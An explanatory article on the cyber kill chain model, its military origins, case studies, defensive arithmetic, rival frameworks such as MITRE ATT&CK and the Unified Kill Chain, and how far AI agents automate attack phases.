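# The cyber kill chain and the automation of cyberattacks by phase

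## What the cyber kill chain is and where it came from

The cyber kill chain is a model that divides an intrusion into a computer network into seven successive phases, from the attacker's first research on a target to the intended theft or damage. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced the model in 2011 in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. They wrote for defenders, reasoning that an attacker has to complete every phase, so a defender who understands the phases can stop the attack at any of them. Researchers now also use the phases to assess which parts of an attack artificial intelligence can carry out and which still require a person.

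The 2011 paper has "intrusion kill chain" in its full title. Lockheed Martin later registered the name "Cyber Kill Chain", and its *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* presents the model as part of a wider method of defence that the company sells.

### The intruders that antivirus software missed

The early dangers on computer networks were viruses and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Antivirus software, which recognises and blocks malicious programs, reduced that danger considerably. By the mid-2000s, companies and agencies with valuable secrets faced a different kind of opponent, which the industry came to call an "advanced persistent threat", or APT. APTs are well-resourced, trained groups that run intrusion campaigns over several years to obtain economic, proprietary or national security information.

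Hutchins and colleagues gathered the public evidence for such groups. In the summer of 2005, British and American computer security bodies warned of emails that targeted particular people and planted programs to steal information. The intrusions lasted a long time and evaded firewalls and antivirus software. Business Week reported in 2008 that intruders had taken rocket designs from NASA. The same year, a witness told a US House of Representatives committee about intrusions in 2007 at several agencies, including the Departments of Defense, State and Commerce.

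Two standard defences failed against these groups, for different reasons. One was prevention, which meant running antivirus software and patching, or installing the software maker's fixes. Attackers often get in through an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. Patching works well against exploits for known flaws, but APT groups also had zero-days, which are flaws that the maker does not know about or has not yet patched when the attack comes. Their malicious programs were custom-made, so antivirus software did not recognise them.

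The other defence was incident response, in which a security team investigates and cleans up after a break-in. Hutchins and colleagues found two mistaken assumptions in it: that the response should begin after the attacker has got in, and that the attacker got in through a fixable flaw. Both are reasonable for a worm, because cleaning the infected machines and closing the hole solves the problem. But if a group wants one company's designs, the same work stops only one attempt, and the group will return with another exploit. Hutchins and colleagues therefore wanted defenders to study the attackers' habits, aims and limits as well as the vulnerability.

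Rick Howard, a security columnist with close to thirty years in the field, recalls in *Kill chain models* (2022) that before the paper by Hutchins and colleagues, defenders bought layers of tools, each meant to catch what the last had missed. They worried about malicious programs and zero-days one at a time and gave little thought to how an attacker worked from beginning to end. Howard describes the paper's effect as a seismic shift. He is an open enthusiast for the model, so that is best taken as one practitioner's impression, but his account of the older thinking agrees with the complaint Hutchins and colleagues made at the time.

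### A name from military targeting

In American military usage, a kill chain is the sequence of steps a force follows to find and strike a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the sequence to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The remark became an unofficial slogan, and the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess". By 2003 the Air Force wanted to complete all six steps in under ten minutes. The magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) reports that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews had fired their mobile missiles and driven off before American aircraft could reach them.

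Hutchins and colleagues took their version from the targeting doctrine that the US Department of Defense issued in April 2007. In that doctrine, "find" means detecting a possible target, "fix" means identifying it and establishing exactly where it is, and "track" means continuing to watch it. "Target" covers deciding to act, choosing the means, and checking that the action complies with the law of armed conflict and other restrictions. "Engage" means carrying out the action, and "assess" means finding out whether it worked and whether to try again. The doctrine allows steps to repeat or run in parallel. For example, a force that loses track of a target probably has to fix its position again.

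Lockheed Martin's 2011 model keeps the military idea of a chain that can be interrupted by breaking any one link, but little else. Military planners use the sequence to describe their own operations, which they want to speed up, whereas the 2011 model describes an opponent's attack so that defenders can stop it. The steps also match only in part. Reconnaissance largely corresponds to "find" and "fix", but no phase of the model corresponds to "assess".

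Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that others had already broken hostile acts into phases. American work on roadside bombs followed the chain from the bombers' funding to the attack. The US Army described terrorist planning as a cycle of seven steps. In computer security, Sakuraba and colleagues had arranged countermeasures along the timeline of an attack in 2008, and Willison and Siponen had borrowed a model from crime prevention to deal with dishonest employees in 2009. The most similar earlier model was an "exploitation life cycle" from the security company Mandiant. Hutchins and colleagues objected that it dealt with what attackers do after breaking in and that it did not match the stages to defensive measures.

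An earlier draft of the model appeared in *Security Intelligence*, a series of posts that Cloppert wrote from 2009 for SANS, a security training organisation. It set out a "cyber kill chain" of six stages ending in exfiltration, the removal of data from the victim's network. Cloppert wrote that some stages could overlap, that the early ones could change places, and that weaponization came second only for convenience. To him, how far the attacker had got mattered more than the order of the stages. A later post in the series has seven phases, with installation as a phase of its own and a broader last phase that no longer assumes theft. Cloppert credited the method to his team's work over the previous six years.

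The 2009 draft placed lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, under command and control. The 2011 paper puts it under the last phase, actions on objectives. Two people who agree about what happened in an attack can therefore assign a large part of the work to different phases.

### The seven phases

According to Hutchins and colleagues, an attacker essentially has to get something harmful across a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside, and act from there. The seven phases describe this process in more detail. To illustrate them, suppose a group of intruders wants the drawings of a new pump from a medium-sized engineering firm.

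1. Reconnaissance is the research, identification and selection of targets. Conference proceedings and mailing lists are typical sources, since they contain email addresses and show who knows whom. The intruders read the firm's website and a conference programme, and learn that an engineer named Marta has given a talk about the pump.

2. Weaponization is the joining of an exploit to a remote access trojan, a hidden program that lets an outsider operate the machine. The result is something the attacker can send, often an ordinary-looking PDF or Office document. The group prepares a file that looks like a form for conference speakers. All this happens on the group's own computers, where the firm cannot see it.

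3. Delivery is the transmission of the weapon to the target. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team saw APT groups use email attachments, websites and USB sticks more than any other route. Marta receives an email, apparently from the conference organisers, with the form attached.

4. Exploitation is the moment at which the intruders' code starts to run. Usually it depends on a flaw in an application or an operating system, though an attacker can also simply talk a person into running the code. Marta opens the form, and a flaw in her document reader sets off the hidden program.

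5. Installation puts the trojan or another "backdoor" in place, so that the attacker keeps a foothold. The program settles on Marta's computer and will still be there tomorrow.

6. Command and control, or C2, is the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. Typically the infected machine opens the channel by contacting a server on the internet. Marta's computer does so, and somebody in the group can now operate it from a distance.

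7. Actions on objectives are whatever the attacker came to do. Most often this means collecting data, encrypting it and taking it out, but an attacker may also alter data, put systems out of action, or use the first machine only as a stepping stone. Marta does not have the drawings. The intruders move from her computer to the one where the firm stores its designs, and copy them.

Security staff also speak of initial access, the point at which an attacker first gets inside a network. The term is a heading in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' observed goals and methods, and is not one of the seven phases. In Marta's case, the third and fourth phases together achieved initial access.

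### Who, or what, does the work

The 2011 paper already contrasted "automated viruses and worms" with the "manually operated" intrusions it focused on, so human labour was part of how it defined the problem. Weaponization typically involved an automated tool, called a weaponizer. In the command and control phase, however, the malicious programs of APT groups especially needed manual interaction, and the open channel gave intruders "hands on the keyboard" inside the network. Cloppert had also noted in the 2009 draft that someone has to respond when an infected machine connects, and that attackers take time off. A few groups responded so promptly that he suspected they worked in shifts.

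A weaponizer of that period was a program that performed a fixed task. Much of the software that professional security testers use is similar. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites Nessus, which scans systems for known weaknesses, and Metasploit, which delivers exploits, as examples. Both work from predefined signatures and scripts, and their results are mostly predictable. A person decides which systems to use them on and what to do with the results.

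An AI agent takes over some of those decisions. It is an AI model, now usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, that works in a loop, choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out and reading the result before choosing again. The software around the model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called the scaffold. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), an essay by a roboticist who builds such agents, compares them with conventional scanners. A scanner goes through a website and flags whatever matches its list, while an agent can pick out the parts that seem promising, try something there and interpret the result.

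"Automated" can therefore cover three different cases. In an assisted step, a person does the work with advice from AI. In an automated step, AI does the work on a person's order. In an autonomous step, AI also chooses what to do next. If one of the intruders asks a chatbot how conference organisers usually write and then composes the email to Marta, delivery is assisted. If the intruder tells an agent to sort the copied files by subject, the sorting is automated. If the agent reads the files, concludes that the newest drawings must be somewhere else and goes to look for them, it is acting autonomously. All three could occur in one attack, so the terms describe single steps better than whole attacks.

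The literature has no agreed scale for automation. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) uses four grades: manual, assisted, augmented and autonomous. According to TechInformed's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 distinguishes AI that assists with steps of an attack from AI that executes the attack. The report concluded at the beginning of 2026 that AI could assist at many steps but could not reliably execute a long sequence without people. Newer systems have since made the conclusion about long sequences out of date.

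Mayoral-Vilches sets out six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars, and defines autonomy more strictly than most. The essay argues that in robotics, an automated machine repeats a specified task, like a welding arm on an assembly line, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers never programmed. By that standard, an agent that chooses how to carry out an assigned task is already more than automated. The three terms above are instead based on who chooses the next step, because reports of attacks reveal this more often than how a system arrived at its behaviour.

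Mayoral-Vilches looks most closely at XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, the practice of attacking systems with their owners' permission to find weaknesses. XBOW reached the top of a leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws to companies. Its makers advertised it as fully autonomous, with no human input, but acknowledged that their security team had reviewed its roughly 1,060 reports before submission. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that XBOW was only semi-autonomous, since anyone with a veto is part of the system. He was developing a rival product, but the review is documented. There is less to dispute when each step is considered separately, because software searched for the flaws and people decided which reports to submit.

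The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive research systems, or 83%, at its Level 3, and found that such systems largely operate without human approval. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, Level 3 is "semi-automated", and a person has to step in whenever something unusual happens. The survey also notes that offensive agents often work independently in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments where mistakes harm nobody and no defender is trying to remove the agents.

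## Why breaking one phase is supposed to stop an attack

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from the seven phases that even well-funded, persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) summarizes the older, conventional view in security, which was that attackers start ahead because technology keeps changing and software contains undiscovered flaws.

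The argument against this view starts from the premise that an intruder has to complete every phase. If so, one successful countermeasure, or mitigation, is enough to end the attempt. For example, if the engineering firm's mail filter rejects the fake conference form addressed to Marta, the exploit inside it never runs, however good it is.

Breaking one phase ends only that attempt, and APT groups try again. Building a new exploit, backdoor and set of servers for every email would soon make their intrusions uneconomical, so they reuse most of what they build. A defender who has studied the previous attempt can recognise whatever a group reuses, so the group has to change every phase to be sure of escaping recognition. According to Hutchins and colleagues, this works only if defenders introduce countermeasures faster than the intruders change their methods.

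The argument depends mostly on the claim about reuse, which the 2011 paper supports mainly with one case. The paper leaves the modelling of intruders' costs to later research and allows that groups might repeat themselves out of convenience, personal preference or ignorance. In earlier posts for SANS, Cloppert argued from human nature that people have favourite tools and websites, and that nobody acts truly at random or has unlimited resources.

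Lockheed Martin still made the same argument seven years later. According to Breaking Defense's *Know Your Enemy* (2018), the company estimated that the most dangerous groups together tried hundreds of distinct techniques against it every year. Its staff thought a group would probably change one or more of the seven steps between attacks, but not all of them. They had a commercial reason to say so, but had also been watching such groups since at least 2003.

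### Indicators and the matrix of defensive actions

Defenders collect indicators to recognise a returning group. Hutchins and colleagues define an indicator as any information that objectively describes an intrusion, and they distinguish three types. An atomic indicator, such as an email address, loses its meaning if split into smaller parts. A computed indicator is derived from incident data. A common example is a hash, a short string calculated from a file and used to identify it. A behavioural indicator combines other indicators to describe how a group usually operates. To adapt Cloppert's example, a group might always email the sales staff a Word document about employee benefits and install the same backdoor.

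Some indicators stay useful longer than others. Cloppert points out that an intruder can easily change a forged sender address but needs some effort to find another unprotected mail server to send through. He also warns that an atomic indicator can implicate an innocent party, since an attack may well come from a legitimate site's address.

Analysts look for indicators along the chain in both directions. A team that discovers an intrusion in the command and control phase can assume that the earlier phases succeeded, and works backwards to find out how. It must reconstruct the delivery to be able to block the next one. For Cloppert, blocking an attachment is also only the start of the team's work. When a filter stops an email, the team works forwards to establish what would have happened if Marta had opened the attachment. The file may contain a new backdoor that the defenders would otherwise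 fail to recognise when it arrived by another route.

A defender's options for using an indicator depend on the phase. Hutchins and colleagues match the seven phases with six actions in a matrix: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The actions come from American military doctrine on information operations. In the delivery phase, for example, an alert employee can detect the attack. In the exploitation phase, monitoring software on a computer can detect an exploit, patching can deny it the flaw it needs, and a memory protection feature can disrupt it once it starts. In the last phase, a defender can deceive intruders with a honeypot, which is a decoy system.

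The matrix has entries in 22 of its 42 cells. The "destroy" column is empty, and command and control has the most entries, with five. A defender who fills in the same matrix for a real network can see the gaps and plan spending around them.

The matrix also explains why the paper criticizes companies that advertised "zero-day protection". A new exploit changes only one phase of an attack. If the group sends it from an address the defender already knows and follows it with a known backdoor, the defender can still stop the attack at those other phases.

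### Three emails in March 2009

Lockheed Martin's response team used this approach against three attempted intrusions in one month. On 3 March 2009, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference that appeared to come from a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. All five had received similar malicious emails before. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced on 19 February but did not patch until 10 March. Opening the file would have installed a backdoor and displayed a harmless form identical to one on the institute's website, so the analysts could tell where the group had done some of its research. A second email, about a missile defence conference, followed the next day with the same exploit and backdoor.

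The third attempt, on 23 March, looked unrelated because it had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file about celebrities without make-up. The file contained a zero-day exploit for a flaw that Microsoft publicly acknowledged ten days later and patched on 12 May. But the group had connected to its webmail service from the same internet address as on 4 March, and the file contained the same backdoor as before. The team recognised this overlap, which Hutchins and colleagues describe as minimal, and stopped the attempt at delivery.

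In the table, a repeated letter within a row means that the group used the same item again.

| Element | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the email | Aerospace conference | Missile defence conference | Celebrities |
| Recipients | A | B | C |
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Internet address of the sender | A | B | B |
| Exploit | Known flaw, no patch yet | Same flaw | Zero-day |
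| Method of concealing the backdoor in the file | A | A | A, with a new key |
| Backdoor | A | A | A |
| Command and control server | A | A | A |

The case shows that a team that knew nothing about a flaw could stop an exploit for it because it knew the group's habits. It does not show how often this works, because the three emails belong to one campaign against one defender, and the people who developed the model also chose and reported the case. The paper also could not have included an intrusion that the team never noticed. The team stopped the third email by a narrow margin. If the group had sent it from a new internet address, the team would have had to detect the attack from the contents of the attachment or, later still, from the backdoor's call to its server.

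### The SecurID intrusion of 2011

In March 2011, intruders broke into RSA, a security company whose SecurID tokens let millions of employees log in to their employers' networks. On 21 May, Lockheed Martin detected an attack on its own network. In a statement a week later, Lockheed Martin (2011) said its security team had noticed the attack almost immediately and that the attackers had compromised no personal data of customers, programmes or employees. RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, then confirmed in an open letter that the attack had used information taken from RSA (quoted in ITPro, *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks*). A Lockheed spokesperson credited the company's work on intelligence analysis (Dark Reading, *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*).

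Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) gives a fuller account, based on a talk by Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity. An intruder had entered the network with a business partner's valid credentials, including that user's SecurID token. "We almost missed it," said Adegbite, whose team at first took the intruder for a new person in the department. The intruder then set off a number of alarms by trying to extract, in stages, data unrelated to the partner's work. Lockheed also had a system that refused information even to authenticated users who had no valid reason to see it. According to Adegbite, the company lost nothing.

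If the account is accurate, it supports the idea that breaking one phase is enough, because the intruder was already inside and failed only at the last phase. It offers less support for the claim about reuse, because the team noticed behaviour that was unusual for that user, and Adegbite mentioned no indicator from an earlier attack.

The whole episode calls for caution. Adegbite dated the intrusion only to "sometime around May or early June", and Dark Reading mentions at least one other attempt in that period, so he may not have been describing the attack of 21 May. If he was, "almost missed it" is hard to reconcile with "almost immediately". SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported at the time that security experts doubted whether the company had disclosed the full extent of the intrusion. Adegbite also said that the company had invested millions of dollars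 in the framework and that it made sense only for organisations likely to attract APT groups.

Money spent on detection can be wasted if nobody acts on the alerts. The Senate committee's staff applied the seven phases to the theft of some 40 million payment card records from the retailer Target in late 2013. They relied on press reports and outside analyses because Target had not finished its investigation. The attackers entered with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. Target's security software issued urgent alerts each time they installed the program that would carry the data out, but the security team neither reacted nor let the software delete the program automatically. In the matrix's terms, Target could detect the attack in the installation phase but did not use the alerts to disrupt it.

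### The arithmetic of trying again

A long sequence of steps is hard to complete even for an intruder who is good at each one. Suppose that an intruder succeeds at each of the seven phases 90% of the time, and that success in one phase doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability of completing all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Over the 32 steps of one test that researchers give to AI agents, the same success rate would give about a 3% chance of completing every step.

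Suppose the defender improves its defenses against one phase, halving the intruder's chance of success there from 90% to 45%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds also halves, to 24%, whichever phase the defender chose.

But the countermeasure achieves very little if the intruder can try ten times. With a 24% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 94% of the time, compared with more than 99% without the countermeasure.

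Lohn (2019) derived the general formula in *Defense in Depth*. If each of *n* independent defences fails with probability *p*, and *N* independent attackers try to get past all of them, the probability of at least one break-in is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The same formula applies to one attacker who makes *N* attempts.

Lohn was fairly optimistic, because the number of defences needed grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. If each defence fails half the time, keeping the risk of any break-in below 5% requires eight defences against ten attackers and only eleven against a hundred. But this benefit comes from strengthening several phases, which is more demanding than breaking one.

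Real phases are not independent. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also multiply the phases' probabilities to estimate how much harm AI could add to cyberattacks. They define each probability as the chance of success given that all the earlier phases have succeeded, which makes the multiplication valid without independence. The estimates must then account for the dependence between phases, but theirs also neglect these correlations.

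Initial access is treated separately because an intruder can get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw. If each route works half the time, independently of the other, the intruder gets in 75% of the time. Closing one route completely only lowers that to 50%. A defender can therefore defeat one method without breaking the phase.

A detected intruder does not always have to start over. In *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021), detection lets the defender send the attacker back to the first step or only to one of the preceding steps, and the attack continues from there.

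All these calculations assume that the tenth attempt meets the same defences as the first. Hutchins and colleagues argue that it should not, because every failed attempt gives the defender new indicators. In an extended version of the invented example, the first attempt still has a 24% chance of success, but after each failure the defender halves the intruder's chance of getting through one more phase, until all seven stand at 45%. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds about 41% of the time, instead of 94%. The first three attempts account for 37 of those 41 percentage points.

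The 2011 paper describes an example of such learning, a seven-month campaign. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a zero-day exploit in what they blocked. The attackers return in March with the same exploit but new weaponization and delivery, and get past the defences that worked in December. A mitigation in another phase stops the attack. By June the defenders have detections and mitigations in every phase from weaponization to command and control.

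Lohn's mathematics gives this reply some support. When attackers resemble one another, the defences that stopped one are more likely to stop the next, so the defender needs far fewer of them. Lohn found this effect much stronger than the opposite one, in which similar defences share a weakness and fail together. Repeated attacks by one group using the same backdoor are about as similar as attacks can be.

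The advantage shrinks when defenders rely on finding and removing intruders. In Lohn's simplest version of that strategy, a network's defences together must hold for longer than it takes to discover and expel an intruder. If discovery and expulsion take ten days and each defence holds for two, the network needs at least six defences. The number needed rises in direct proportion to the number of attackers. Lohn considered the strategy untenable for organisations that face many attackers, unless they can slow attackers down a great deal and respond quickly.

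AI could change both how many attacks intruders attempt and how much it costs to vary them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack using four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage done. In their estimates, all four contributed to the added risk from AI, and none dominated across the nine scenarios. They advised against basing decisions on the exact figures. If AI only increased the number of attempts, defenders would have more material to learn from. But if AI also makes it cheap to build a new backdoor and rent new servers for every attempt, intruders lose their economic reason to reuse old ones, and defenders will see fewer backdoors and servers they recognise.

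## Criticisms of the seven phases, and rival models

The argument that defenders can stop an attack by breaking one phase depends on the premise that every intruder has to complete all seven. Since at least 2013, critics have pointed to attacks that skip some phases or take place almost entirely in the last one.

### Insiders and stolen passwords

Patrick Reidy, the FBI's chief information security officer, called the Lockheed Martin model excellent for attacks but said it "doesn't exactly work for insider threats" (*Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*). He was describing what the bureau had learned from its programme for finding insiders, which it built in response to the discovery in 2001 that one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, had spied for foreign intelligence services for 22 years (Kerner, 2013, *RSA 2013*).

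An employee who copies files they can already access at work needs no exploit, malicious email or backdoor. Internet News' *FBI Outlines Recommendations for Insider Theats #rsac* (2013) quotes Reidy's description of insiders as "authorized users, doing authorized things for malicious purposes". He proposed a separate chain of four steps: recruitment or a personal tipping point, then searching for data, collecting it and removing it. The first step, which has no counterpart in the 2011 model, matters because only about 5% of the 65 espionage cases Reidy reviewed involved people who had bad intentions when hired.

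Reidy looked for insiders by measuring changes in how much data each person moved. His test group combined the espionage cases with more than 200 employees whose conduct was questionable. In that group, 21% showed unusual volumes more than once in 90 days, compared with 12% of everyone else. At those rates, an organisation with ten spies among 10,000 employees would flag two of the spies and about 1,200 innocent people. According to Nextgov's *Insider Threats ≠ Hackers* (2013), Reidy found personnel records much more valuable than monitoring software, because they show who faces discipline or dismissal and whose work is getting worse.

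Sean Mason, who had directed incident response at General Electric, defended the model in *Leveraging The Kill Chain For Awesome* (2014). He argued that an insider still carries out reconnaissance inside the organisation, exploits weak controls, possibly installs software and certainly pursues an objective. This works as a description, but it stretches "exploitation" from running hostile code to taking advantage of any lax rule. Patching and memory protection, the 2011 paper's recommended defences for that phase, would not have stopped Hanssen.

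Reidy warned against counting outsiders with stolen passwords as insiders. The thieves who robbed Target got in with a contractor's credentials and needed no exploit, but they later had to install programs. The model therefore fitted the start of their attack badly and the rest quite well.

### Work that defenders cannot see

Reconnaissance and weaponization mostly happen on the attacker's side. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) dismissed both phases, and also the third, delivery, as steps that security staff cannot directly influence.

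He was wrong about delivery, because Lockheed Martin's team stopped the third email of March 2009 at that phase. The same case is the best reply to him on the other two phases, because the attachments gave the analysts evidence of the group's preparations that they could use against the next email. For reconnaissance, the 2011 paper also suggests studying who visits the organisation's website, although an attacker reading a staff list is hard to distinguish from other visitors.

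Engel's point still holds for a group's first attack, when the defender has nothing to reconstruct. Sean Malone, who simulated attacks for a living, gave an example in his 2016 conference talk, *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resilience*. He estimated that attackers who want to sabotage a specialised system spend between one week and three months building software for it, often on a copy of the system in their own laboratory, and he entered "N/A" under ways to detect this.

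### Months of activity in one phase

Engel also complained that the model gives too little weight to the seventh phase, which can take months and consist of thousands of small steps, while the first six take relatively little time. He had in mind the recent attacks on Target, JPMorgan and Home Depot, and he thought the model encouraged companies to guard the perimeter of their networks and neglect what happened inside. He advised them to concentrate on the seventh phase and watch for unusual behaviour by users and computers. Engel had a commercial interest in this advice because he had founded a company that analysed such behaviour.

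Mason conceded that the criticism was "technically correct" and replied that teams could divide the last phase into smaller steps, as some teams he knew already did. That solves the problem within one team, but if every team invents its own steps, they can no longer compare their results.

Malone proposed a standard division that keeps the seven phases for breaking into the network and adds two chains for steps that the 2011 model groups under one name. In the first added chain, attackers explore the internal network, exploit weaknesses there, obtain higher privileges and move to restricted areas. In the second, they study the target system, gain access to it, build software to subvert it, and install and activate that software. For example, thieves who want to redirect a bank's queued wire transfers must first learn how its payment system works.

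### Loops, shortcuts and parallel steps

Attackers often repeat phases, although a numbered list suggests that they go through each one once, in order. For example, they break into one machine, look around, find a password, log in to a second machine and look around again. Engel noted that command and control also continues for as long as attackers need to direct the machines. Malone instead depicted an attack as a spiral, and as a tree in which most branches end in failure and one reaches the objective.

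The model's developers had partly anticipated this, since Cloppert's 2009 draft allowed stages to overlap or change order. A defender can also treat each new machine as the start of another chain.

Shortcuts weaken the argument that defenders have the advantage more than loops do, because they reduce the number of places where an attack can fail. If a stolen password makes weaponization, exploitation and installation unnecessary, only four phases remain. For an intruder with a 90% chance of succeeding at each phase, that raises the overall chance of success from 48% to about 66%. Loops help because an intruder who fails to open one server can try a different password from inside the network, without getting past the mail filter again.

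### MITRE ATT&CK

The most widely used alternative is the ATT&CK catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation. It sorts attackers' behaviour by tactics, which are the reasons for an action, and techniques, which are the ways of carrying it out. For example, "credential access" is the tactic of stealing account names and passwords, and the catalogue lists many techniques for it. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker may repeat or skip them.

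According to MITRE's *Updates* of October 2026, the current version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques for organisations' computer networks. Separate lists cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Older descriptions give 14 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* of April 2026 explains that the number rose that month because MITRE split "defense evasion" into "stealth" (attempts to look like normal activity) and "defense impairment" (attempts to break security tools).

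ATT&CK most directly fixes the crowded last phase. It treats discovery, credential access, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration as separate tactics, so defenders can see which of them they fail to detect. It also gave defenders a common vocabulary. Howard recalls that before the first version appeared in 2013, security companies and government agencies each used their own terms, and sharing a report required a lot of manual conversion.

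The catalogue's flexibility is also a weakness, because a list of the techniques a group used does not show which came first or which step made another possible. Two attacks that used the same techniques could have followed very different routes, and a defender would have to interrupt them at different steps.

### The Unified Kill Chain

In his 2017 master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, Paul Pols combined the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK, trying to restore the order of the phases without losing detail. He developed the result, the Unified Kill Chain, with the Dutch security company Fox-IT.

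The Unified Kill Chain has 18 phases in three groups. The first group covers getting into the network: reconnaissance, resource development, delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence, defence evasion, and command and control. The second covers moving through it: pivoting (using a controlled machine as a relay to reach others that the attacker cannot contact directly), discovery, privilege escalation, execution, credential access and lateral movement. The last group consists of collection, exfiltration, impact and objectives.

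Pols put the phases in the order attackers usually reach them, but allowed for attackers who skip, repeat or reorder them. For example, when an intruder reaches a second machine and repeats discovery and credential access there, an analyst can record this as a loop within one attack. Pols also gave social engineering, the manipulation of people, its own phase, so analysts no longer have to classify every entry as the exploitation of a software flaw.

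This freedom undoes some of the gain in precision. A model that allows any deviation from its order cannot be wrong about the order, and it no longer supports the claim that an attacker must complete every phase. The model's 18 phases are also harder to explain to a company's directors. Mason valued the seven phases partly because they let him tell non-specialists how an attack had happened.

### One intrusion in three models

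The differences are easier to see in the theft of the pump drawings from Marta's firm. Suppose the intruders do not know where the drawings are, and they find a saved password that opens the design server.

| Event | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK tactic | Unified Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group reads the firm's website and picks Marta | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| It prepares the harmful form | Weaponization | Resource development | Resource development |
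| It emails the form | Delivery | Initial access | Delivery |
| Marta believes the email and opens the form, and the code runs | Exploitation | Execution | Social engineering, exploitation |
| The hidden program secures its place on her computer | Installation | Persistence | Persistence |
| Her computer contacts the group's server | Command and control | Command and control | Command and control |
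| The intruders look around the network | Actions on objectives | Discovery | Discovery |
| They find the saved password | Actions on objectives | Credential access | Credential access |
| They log in to the design server | Actions on objectives | Lateral movement | Lateral movement |
| They gather the drawings | Actions on objectives | Collection | Collection |
| They send the drawings out | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration | Exfiltration |

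The 2011 model describes the break-in clearly and identifies six chances for the firm to stop it before the intruders begin to explore. It then groups five different events into the last phase, so a firm that could detect password theft but not file copying would see only that it had some coverage of that phase.

ATT&CK labels those five events separately. But if the first password fails and the intruders have to search again, the labels stay the same, and only a separate record of times would show the second search. The Unified Kill Chain can show the return to discovery. It also has a final phase for the group's larger purpose, such as helping a rival manufacturer, which no ATT&CK tactic covers.

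Howard thinks choosing between the models is a mistake, because the kill chain provides a strategy and ATT&CK provides the detail needed to carry it out. He adds a third, the Diamond Model, which US Defense Department researchers published in 2011. It describes each event by four features: the adversary, the capability used, the infrastructure and the victim. An analyst who records these features for every phase can see when two incidents share a server or a tool and so probably belong to one campaign.

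All three models in the table leave out who or what carried out each step. The row about looking around the network, for example, would read the same whether that step was assisted, automated or autonomous.

### The claim that AI makes the model obsolete

In 2025 and 2026, critics raised a new objection, that AI makes attacks so fast that dividing them into phases no longer helps. Vectra AI's *The Cyber Kill Chain* makes a typical claim about this speed, that AI-powered attacks compress the whole chain "to minutes, not hours". Vectra sells automated detection, and it takes the figure from another security company. The page still recommends using the kill chain together with ATT&CK.

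Malone's talk gives a rough idea of the earlier pace. He estimated that exploring an internal network took one to two weeks or more, exploiting weaknesses there took two days, gaining high privileges took one to three days, and lateral movement took four hours. Studying the target system and building software for it took between one week and three months each, while the remaining steps took an hour or less. In total, the work after entry lasted from about three and a half weeks to more than six months, and research and software development accounted for at least four-fifths of it. These are one practitioner's estimates for elaborate attacks, and he did not explain how he reached them. But they suggest that an AI system that reads documents and writes code quickly would shorten the slowest parts most.

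Faster attacks matter most to a security team that relies on finding and removing intruders. Six defences that each hold for two days give such a team just under twelve days to respond. If AI gets through each defence in two hours, the team has less than twelve hours, and an attack that starts on a Friday evening may be over before anyone reads the alert. Faster attacks do much less to weaken blocks that work without human approval.

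The logical order of an attack comes from dependencies between its steps. Intruders cannot copy a file before they have access to it, or direct a machine they do not control. An agent that completes the steps in ten minutes still has to satisfy those conditions. Intruders who run many agents at once can explore fifty machines in parallel, but they still need access to each machine before they can steal from it. A countermeasure that removes a necessary condition therefore works however fast the attack is, provided it is in place beforehand.

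Recent changes to ATT&CK are consistent with this. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but the number of tactics stayed at 15. At MITRE's conference in October 2025, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued more broadly that attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years and that new technologies create an illusion of change, according to the summary in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*. His talk came before the AI-run attacks of 2026, so it is better evidence of human attackers' habits than of what agents will do.

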